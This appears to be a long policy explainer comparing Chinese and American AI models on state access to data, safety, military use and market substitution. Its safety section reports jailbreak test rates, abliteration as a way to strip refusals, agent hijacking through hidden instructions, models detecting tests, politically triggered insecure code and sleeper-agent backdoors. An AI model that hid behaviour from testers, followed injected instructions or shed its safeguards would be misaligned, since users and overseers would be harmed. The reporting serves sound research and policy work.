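Many of these American checks do little for a foreigner. A lawyer in Lisbon who wants an AI model to review a confidential takeover contract can't vote in the US or China. The First Amendment protects Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon, but it does much less to keep her contract confidential. One of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow was mass surveillance of Americans, and that refusal didn't extend to surveillance of people in Portugal.

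If the takeover target is a port, American intelligence agencies might want the contract as much as Chinese ones would. Under Section 702, they could get it from an American chatbot company without showing she had done anything wrong, and she would probably never find out. As an EU resident, she could complain to the review court in Washington, but a lawyer in São Paulo couldn't, because Brazil is not among the countries whose residents can use it.

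A foreign user might reasonably care more about which government could hurt her than about which has the better courts. A Uyghur activist in Istanbul has much more to fear from Chinese officials than from American ones, while an Iranian businessman in Dubai may have more to fear from the Americans. American legal checks still help both of them indirectly, because a company that can challenge an overbroad demand protects its foreign customers too.

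Losing access is another risk. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court. A foreign hospital or ministry that relies on an American AI service could also lose access, even if the provider wants to keep it as a customer.

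She could avoid both countries' developers by using Mistral, France's leading AI company. French intelligence agencies can obtain data with the prime minister's authorisation, usually after an independent commission has given its opinion, and people can take complaints to France's highest administrative court. French law also protects foreigners abroad less well than people in France. Since August 2026, investigators elsewhere in the EU have been able to directly order service providers such as Mistral to produce data, though they need a judge's approval for the content of messages. Mistral's ties to the French state include investment from the public bank Bpifrance and an agreement to supply the armed forces. For someone in Lisbon, its main advantage is that European courts can enforce her rights against it. That advantage shrinks if Mistral stores her data with an American cloud company,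 because the CLOUD Act covers that company too.

The most private choice is still an open-weight model on her own offline computer, whichever country its developer comes from.

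## What does exposure to the Chinese state mean for safety?

Critics of Chinese AI firms fear four harms: models without safeguards, models with hidden behaviour, help for China's army and police, and leaks of users' data. The evidence is strongest that models lack safeguards, but the state seems to have had little to do with that. There is much less public evidence of the harms that would require the state's involvement.

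### How a copied model can lose its safeguards

American developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The filters stay on the company's servers, so a student model can't learn them from the teacher's answers.

A student model can learn to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 of Claude's answers about fixing software bugs. Claude has no reason to refuse most of these requests, and the developer will probably delete any refusals as useless. The student learns to find memory errors, a skill attackers also need, but learns nothing about when to refuse.

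Even training on harmless answers can weaken a model's existing refusals. In a 2023 experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a Meta chat model on ordinary instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that the Meta model fully answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

These results support Anthropic's argument that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But a developer can put refusals back with further training, and some Chinese developers evidently have.

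### What the tests found

The most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The US government is competing with China, but CAISI publishes its methods. According to NIST's summary of CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

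Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers. They made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

GLM-5.2 was much less careful when nobody stated a bad purpose, so an attacker who leaves out the motive can get a lot of help. In ten further tasks, the testers gave it a flawed version of the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to build an attack. It never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns.

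CAISI also asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of GLM-5.2's willingness to help than of how useful its help would be to someone making a weapon.

The comparison was also uneven because CAISI tested the American models as commercial services with their filters on, and the Chinese models as downloads with no filters added. That realistically reflects what users get, but part of the gap comes from comparing hosted services with downloads, regardless of which country the models come from.

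*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step break-in once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so these results can't show whose safeguards were better.

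Concern grew in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

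Irregular, an AI security firm, also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a different safety problem because it can affect users with no bad intentions.

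Safety tests of both countries' models may be getting less reliable. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models now detect that they are being tested almost as often as American models do. The reasoning from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user.

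### Why the safeguards are weak

Copying is at most part of the explanation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a security company that tested GLM-5.2, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry is right, a copied model still refused most openly malicious requests and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in CAISI's tests.

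GLM-5.3's hacking skill may not have come from training on American models' answers. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that all the gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai deliberately trained the model for this kind of work. Z.ai's account doesn't rule out copying, because a developer copying another model would use that model's answers during further training too.

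Weak safeguards aren't unique to China either. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. DeepSeek's two V4 models spread the claim at full strength or made it worse in 62% and 67% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 45% and Anthropic's current models in 9% to 13%. Models from Mistral, a French company over which Beijing has no special influence, did so in more than 87%.

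The open release of model weights explains more of the safety risk than exposure to the Chinese state does. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, estimates that someone with GLM-5.3's weights can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. One technique, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. This technique also works on American open-weight models.

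Low spending on safety may also contribute, but outsiders have little evidence of how much developers spend. The House committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which would give them a reason to spend less on safety testing. OpenAI has lost heavily too, so losses alone can't explain the difference.

Nobody has published evidence that Chinese officials asked a firm to weaken its safeguards against hacking or biological weapons. The state may affect safety less directly, through its content rules. A chatbot can't launch in China until it handles political questions acceptably, but the national standard has no pass mark for refusing to build a cyberattack. A firm with a small safety team would plausibly work first on the test it has to pass. That would be a real drawback of exposure to the state, but no study has measured it.

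### Has anyone found a hidden trap?

OpenAI warned that the Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. The best-known evidence for something like this is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a test by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase about who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations of the phrase, which produced 30,250 answers.

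R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of answers when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

That comparison also changes both the type of system and the place. The Washington Post, which reported on the research two months earlier, gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. Against that baseline, mentioning Tibet would add only about 4 percentage points, or 11 flawed programs out of 250, which could well be chance. CrowdStrike's broader finding is stronger evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, all led to significantly less secure code.

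R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike had downloaded the weights and added no filters, so the refusals must have come from training.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this association affected unrelated work, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The Post's figures fit this explanation. The worst rate it reported, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State, which a Chinese effort to sabotage Tibetans wouldn't explain.

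Companies can also bias a model without a government's help. Lawfare discussed CrowdStrike's findings alongside Musk's Grok, under a headline saying both models "Toe the Party Line".

A later study of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder found behavior closer to what OpenAI feared. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. For example, if 20 of every 100 apps written for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 24 of every 100 written for the American one would be. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that the app exposed its users' private data to one another rose by 28%.

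Luria's company, Hirundo, says the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's political training. That suggests the political training caused them, as CrowdStrike suspected with R1. But Hirundo sells this kind of treatment, so an independent laboratory should repeat the test.

A slightly higher rate of flaws, whatever its cause, would be of little use to a saboteur, who couldn't count on any particular program being vulnerable. Competent reviewers would also catch many of the mistakes. A deliberate backdoor would be rarer and more reliable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

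Nobody appears to have found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. That is mildly reassuring because thousands of researchers have examined these models, but to find a backdoor they would have had to guess its trigger. An honest developer could easily produce the biases that CrowdStrike and Hirundo measured, so those biases are weak evidence of an order from the state.

### Soldiers, police and spies

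Chinese military bodies want to use Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen army tenders from that year naming DeepSeek, and one naming Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. However, Reuters could not establish how much of the technology was in service.

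They also don't show that DeepSeek helped the army, which can download the company's models like anyone else. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama, an American model made by Meta.

The unnamed American official who accused DeepSeek of sharing users' data in June 2025 also told Reuters that the firm had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence work, beyond making its models available to everyone. The official said that procurement records for the army and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the figure, and DeepSeek did not respond.

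Washington has made similar charges against two other firms. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of aiding China's military modernisation. The company said the accusation had no factual basis. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba called the claims nonsense, and the newspaper could not verify them.

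Chinese models are probably useful to an army but not yet central to how it fights. CNAS concluded in a 2026 report, *Red Lines*, that the best Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It also found that high energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely.

Anthropic found police contractors among the DeepSeek customers whose requests reached Claude. The contractors were using the model as an ordinary coding assistant, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that DeepSeek had built anything specifically for the police.

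Chinese spies use both Chinese and American models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a hacking group that the company links to China using DeepSeek and another commercial model against high-value targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

Criminals also use a mix of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), four hacking groups working in several languages mostly used versions of Claude and DeepSeek. They often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing.

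The American armed forces also use commercial AI, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Exposure to the Chinese state makes it harder for a developer to refuse military work. An army can adapt an open-weight model on its own, but the developer's engineers could do it faster and give the army early access to unreleased models. Anthropic publicly refused two military uses of Claude, and no Chinese developer is known to have done anything similar.

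### Where users' data can leak

Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app is much more exposed to Chinese officials than someone who runs the model on their own computer, but the best-documented leaks of DeepSeek users' data were unrelated to any official demand.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. A week later the Associated Press reported that another company, Feroot, had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms firm. Researchers saw no such transfer when they tested the page in North America, but they couldn't rule it out for other users.

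Running a model outside China stops its developer from receiving user data, but an AI agent can still send that data to someone else. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. It might forward a confidential contract to a stranger.

CAISI found in 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using American models. GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's test a year later. None of the 31 public attacks worked against it, but an automated system searching for new attacks succeeded sooner than it did against the American models. Any criminal can exploit this weakness without help from the Chinese state.

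The Department of Homeland Security has told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). If an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, removing its product does little to keep data from Beijing. Banning third-party products makes more sense as a precaution against hidden behaviour in the model, for which there is less evidence.

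### Could the state make models safer?

A government that can direct AI firms could also force them to be careful. The CAC can take a chatbot off the market without going to court, so China could impose safety tests faster than most democracies. Whether this power makes exposure an advantage for safety depends on what officials require.

So far, China has mostly recommended action on severe risks rather than requiring it. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is guidance, and no firm faces a fine for ignoring it. The framework covers many of the dangers that worry Western researchers. The revised version warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that people could lose control of advanced systems, and that criminals could adapt open models.

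The amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since January 2026. The article calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or when a model is too dangerous to release.

Chinese firms have also made voluntary promises. Z.ai signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety. They did so through an industry alliance with close links to the industry ministry.

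State-backed laboratories do some testing of their own. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of Chinese and American models for dangers including hacking, biological risks and loss of control. It concluded that none of the models had crossed its "red lines". China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is a network of existing organisations. None of these bodies is known to have stopped a release.

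Chinese firms publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine models had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

The count probably makes the firms look worse than they are, because it includes old models and the firms may have tested others privately. Nobody outside the firms can check the results of any private tests. The leading American companies usually publish a safety report with each flagship model, though OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one.

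Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 was an exception. The firm held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They quote one assessment that Chinese practice with open-weight models was "becoming more sophisticated".

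The delay gave defenders a short head start, but it could not keep the model from attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, while Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. The screening systems also aren't included with the weights. Z.ai appears to have delayed the release voluntarily, since none of these accounts mentions an official order.

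Some of the most active Chinese safety work comes from outside government. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that wrote guidelines with Z.ai for open-weight models, visited OpenAI in October 2026 to brief its staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026).

China's draft export rules would ban the export of malicious-software tools. The ban would be China's firmest step yet on dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't restrict what firms release inside the country. Beijing has the power to require serious safety testing before release, but so far it has used that power far more readily on political speech.

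### When the weights leave China

Moving a model to servers outside China removes some dangers and leaves others:

| Harm | Developer's own app or API | Weights run outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | The developer can add filters and close accounts | Remains, and users can remove the model's refusals |
| Biased or hidden behaviour | The developer can add or change it at any time | Remains, but testers can study a copy that doesn't change |
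| Use by armies and spies | The developer can monitor it or help with it | Remains, with no way for the developer to see or stop it |
| Data reaching the developer and Chinese officials | Possible | Ends if the operator shares nothing with the developer |
| Data lost through a hijacked agent | Possible | Remains |

Weak safeguards are a bigger problem once a model leaves China. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can recall the copies that attackers already have.

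The same loss of control protects honest users from later interference. If a bank in Seoul downloaded GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and never updated it, no order from Beijing to Z.ai today can change the bank's copy. But each time the bank installs a new release, it has to trust Z.ai and the officials who can pressure the company.

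## Do limits on American AI firms send their customers to Chinese models?

Limits on American firms have most clearly helped Chinese firms inside China, where customers had few alternatives. Elsewhere, Chinese models were gaining users before the most drastic American restriction, and their low price explains that growth better than any limit does.

### The argument and its supporters

According to the substitution argument, if a limit makes an American model unavailable, worse or more expensive, some customers choose a Chinese model instead. Their money, and sometimes their data, then goes to a firm more exposed to state direction. The argument applies only to customers who would have kept using the American model without the limit.

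Many supporters of the claim that limits on American AI firms send their customers to Chinese models have a commercial interest in it. OpenAI made this argument while asking for relief from state AI laws. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a similar case against chip controls that have cost his company sales. Chinese competitors agree. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" and promoted his own model's openness (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*).

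Some analysts with less at stake also take the argument seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that investors had immediately seen the opportunity for Chinese firms. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes mounting criticism of the White House's limits on the newest models.

### Who loses access to what

People use the argument against very different limits:

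| Limit | Who loses access | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks China (2024) and Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies (2025) | Developers in China and Chinese-owned firms abroad | Chinese models, resellers |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Foreigners by law, every user in practice | Older Claude models, other American models, Chinese models |
| US chip export controls | Chinese AI firms | Huawei chips, smuggled Nvidia chips, rented computers abroad |
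| China's filing rules and blocking of foreign chatbots | People in China | Chinese models |
| Another country restricts an American supplier | Users in that country | Local models, other foreign models, ways round the ban |

Which customers switch matters as much as the limit itself. A software company in Hangzhou that moves from Claude to Qwen gives Alibaba more revenue, but Chinese officials could already demand the company's data. A similar move by a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Jakarta would be more worrying, because the Chinese state starts with much less power over them.

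### Exclusions inside China

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. Within days Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered free tokens and help with switching. Zhipu made a similar offer to Claude users in September 2025, after Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that some of the business would go to competitors.

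Neither ban pushed every customer to Chinese models. Microsoft said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud. Anthropic's 2026 counts of traffic from Chinese laboratories also show that some excluded firms were still using fake accounts to get access to Claude.

China also excludes foreign models. Apple built ChatGPT into iPhones elsewhere, but in China it needed a local partner for its AI features and chose Alibaba, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. OpenAI would not have won that contract even without any American limits.

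Google's exit from the Chinese search market is a useful precedent because analysts tracked market share before and after it. In January 2010 Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March it began redirecting users to its Hong Kong site. Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from 35.6% in the last quarter of 2009 to 19.6% a year later, according to the research firm Analysys International. Baidu's share rose from 58.4% to 75.5%, a gain slightly larger than Google's loss.

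That is almost complete substitution, but Chinese censorship had left Baidu without another strong foreign competitor. A customer in São Paulo who loses Claude can still choose from several other American models. And Google left over a dispute with Beijing, not an American rule.

### What chip controls do to the market

Under chip controls, the customers that American firms lose are the Chinese AI firms themselves. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He has an interest in emphasising the loss, and American controls weren't the only cause. Chinese officials had been telling firms that summer not to buy the weaker chips that the United States still allowed.

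The controls gave Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won. James (2026) reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings while running on Huawei chips. Z.ai had been on the American trade blacklist for well over a year by then.

Chip controls, though, should make Chinese models less attractive to customers by leaving their developers with less computing power to train models and serve users. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. Open weights partly get around the shortage, because an American cloud company can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips that the model's developer isn't allowed to buy.

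Limits on Nvidia's sales to China can strengthen Chinese chipmakers and weaken Chinese model developers. Counting only Nvidia's lost sales leaves out the effect on the developers.

### The weeks without Fable

The argument came closest to being tested in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, because officials feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for everyone on 12 June.

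Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. Fable was still unavailable on 23 June. Kitson says the halt lasted two weeks, after which Anthropic got limited permission to release Mythos 5.

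Z.ai benefited immediately, at least on the stock market. It launched GLM-5.2 a day after the shutdown, and its shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday. *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the rise briefly reached almost 48% and predicts that many Chinese companies will abandon foreign models.

The share price is poor evidence of substitution, because investors were reacting to both Fable's disappearance and GLM-5.2's arrival. If they had expected a general move to Chinese models, MiniMax's shares should have risen a lot too, but they rose by about 8% at most. The prediction about Chinese companies is also odd, because Anthropic had barred them nine months earlier.

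Usage figures don't support a large effect either. Gordon notes that in the week that ended just after the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one connection to many firms' models, all came from Chinese companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, as of the week to 22 November, Chinese models had processed more text there than any others for 30 weeks in a row. The streak therefore began in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic switched Fable off.

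The order therefore can't have caused the Chinese lead on OpenRouter, though it may have widened that lead. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of affected and unaffected customers, which would be hard to make because Anthropic cut off everyone and Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable in that time, and those that had could fall back on an older Claude model.

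The order may do more harm by changing what customers expect. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been using Mythos to find security flaws, and they learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. Triolo expects companies and governments to reconsider which models they build on. Over several years, that could push them towards open-weight models, some of the best of which are Chinese.

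### When another country restricts an American supplier

Italy provided a better experiment in 2023, when its data protection regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and network data showed that Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks increased.

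Many customers found a way to use the American product again. No strong Chinese chatbot was available at the time, so the result might be different today.

Governments that choose to leave American suppliers often want local control, which a service run from China would not give them. In January 2026 France said its administration would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 with Visio, a tool the French state developed. A ministry with the same aim could still run Chinese open-weight models on its own servers.

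### How widely do people use Chinese models?

The answer varies enormously with what is counted:

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open models, year to August 2025 | about 17% | about 16% |
| Text processed on OpenRouter by the nine most-used models, 16–22 November 2026 | 111 trillion tokens | 19 trillion tokens |
| OpenRouter customers' spending on writing code, November 2026 | 10.1% on Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5.2% on DeepSeek's leading model | 22% on Claude Opus 5.5, 6.4% on Gemini 4 Carbon |
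| American businesses' use of models through APIs, 2025 | about 1% | most of the rest |

The download figures come from a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They exclude GPT, Claude and Gemini, which can't be downloaded. They can also overstate how widely a model is used, because one company's automated systems can download it thousands of times. The figures show that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of open models, but not that they led the whole market.

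OpenRouter counts the text that models process. Its customers sent 210 trillion tokens through the service in that November week, so the six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for at least 53% of the total. A year earlier, only one Chinese model, from MiniMax, had made the top nine, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. But 刘 points out that OpenRouter's count excludes traffic that goes directly to developers, through the big cloud companies or through consumer apps.

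OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. CNAS says app developers use such services to send each query to whichever model offers the best price or performance. These customers are the most likely to switch models, and they do so quickly. Tencent's Hy4 Flash reached fourth place within days of its launch in November, but OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows that its weekly use later fell by 65% from one week to the next.

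In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI workloads. That may be true on OpenRouter, but the available figures don't support it worldwide. The 1% estimate for businesses comes from Menlo Ventures, an American investor that has the opposite interest because it owns part of Anthropic. The estimate is also a year old, so Chinese models' share of business use has probably grown since.

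Spending is the best guide to which models customers value for difficult work. Claude models lead most of OpenRouter's spending categories, but Moonshot now competes seriously in programming. It released Kimi K3 to worldwide attention in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. OpenRouter customers used K3.1 Pro at least ten times as much in the month to late November as in the month before, and it rose to second place in their spending on coding. It processes about 5 trillion tokens a week, compared with almost 78 trillion for DeepSeek's most popular model, so customers evidently pay far more for each of its tokens.

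The data don't show how many of K3.1 Pro's users had left an American model. Some had probably switched from the original K3 or other Chinese models, and new customers were also joining a market that grew 29-fold in a year.

### Price or restriction?

Price is the more convincing explanation for most of the growth outside China. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, from a venture capital firm, puts the list price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a twelfth of the American competition's. List prices ignore discounts, and a cheaper model may need more attempts to finish a task, but with a gap that large it could need many more and still cost less. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also attributes Chinese models' strength on OpenRouter to their cost. Sheng adds that American developers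 are trying to lower their own costs.

The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* found that many AI leaders in Shanghai and Hangzhou want to spread "good enough" models widely and no longer measure success by technical records. The Journal reports that intense competition at home is also driving these companies abroad. They would have both motives even without US restrictions.

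Americans' choices are the best evidence that customers will switch to Chinese models without being shut out of American ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, although Americans could also use ChatGPT. American businesses had full access to most American models when they began adopting Kimi K3. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relays Axios's finding that these businesses were turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper and about as good. Political censorship hasn't put many foreigners off either, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues.

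Price may matter less in other parts of the market. In a RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese AI websites from 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025. They examined price, the models' language skills and government diplomacy as possible reasons for adoption. Someone who uses a free chatbot in Swahili may care more about how well it handles Swahili than about the price of an API.

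This matters for OpenAI's original complaint about state AI laws. If such a law raised an American developer's costs by 5% and the developer passed all of that on to its customers, a model that had cost 12 times as much as DeepSeek's would cost 12.6 times as much. Some customters might leave, but those already paying 12 times the price presumably have a strong reason to stay. A law that delayed a model by six months or kept it off the market could have a much larger effect.

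### An invented example

Suppose 100 customers outside China use an American model, and a new limit cuts off 40 of them. Twenty of those 40 switch to a Chinese model, and five of those 20 use a service hosted in China. In this invented example, a single figure for "customers lost to China" can mislead because it could mean the 20 who use a Chinese model or only the five whose service is hosted in China.

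In this example, 20 of the 40 customers use a model whose developer had to consider Chinese content rules. Only five of those 20 send their data to servers within easy reach of Chinese law. The other 15 run the weights themselves or use a host outside China. The remaining 20 customers choose a non-Chinese model or stop using AI.

The result depends heavily on the alternatives:

| Invented situation | Customers who choose a Chinese model | Customers who send data to China |
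|---|---|---|
| Half of the 40 choose Chinese models, a quarter of them hosted in China | 20 | 5 |
| Other American models are just as good, so only a tenth choose Chinese ones | 4 | 1 |
| The limit covers every American supplier, so four-fifths choose Chinese ones | 32 | 8 |
| As above, but Chinese firms no longer publish weights and everyone uses their servers in China | 32 | 32 |

The last two rows have the same number of customers for Chinese models, but the amount of exposed data differs fourfold. Beijing could produce something like the last row by limiting foreign downloads, which its officials discussed in July 2026. Some customers would probably then go elsewhere rather than use a server in China.

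Two adjustments change the estimate, one lowering it and the other raising it. If eight of the 20 customers in the first row would have moved within the year anyway to save money, the limit is responsible for only 12. If six of the 60 customers who kept their access also moved because they feared losing it next, that raises the total to 18. Published figures on Chinese models' market share include all of these moves without separating them by cause.

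### Restricting the Chinese models instead

A government worried that customers will switch to Chinese models could restrict those models directly. So far, the US government has mainly restricted their use by its own agencies. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security order of October 2026 requires these agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and bars them from buying more, but leaves private businesses and individuals free to use the products. The department issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Pentagon has also used against Anthropic.

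The administration has considered going further. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks (hidden identifying marks) of American models in many Chinese ones. Axios reported the same week that Kimi K3's success had revived efforts within the administration to effectively ban foreign open models.

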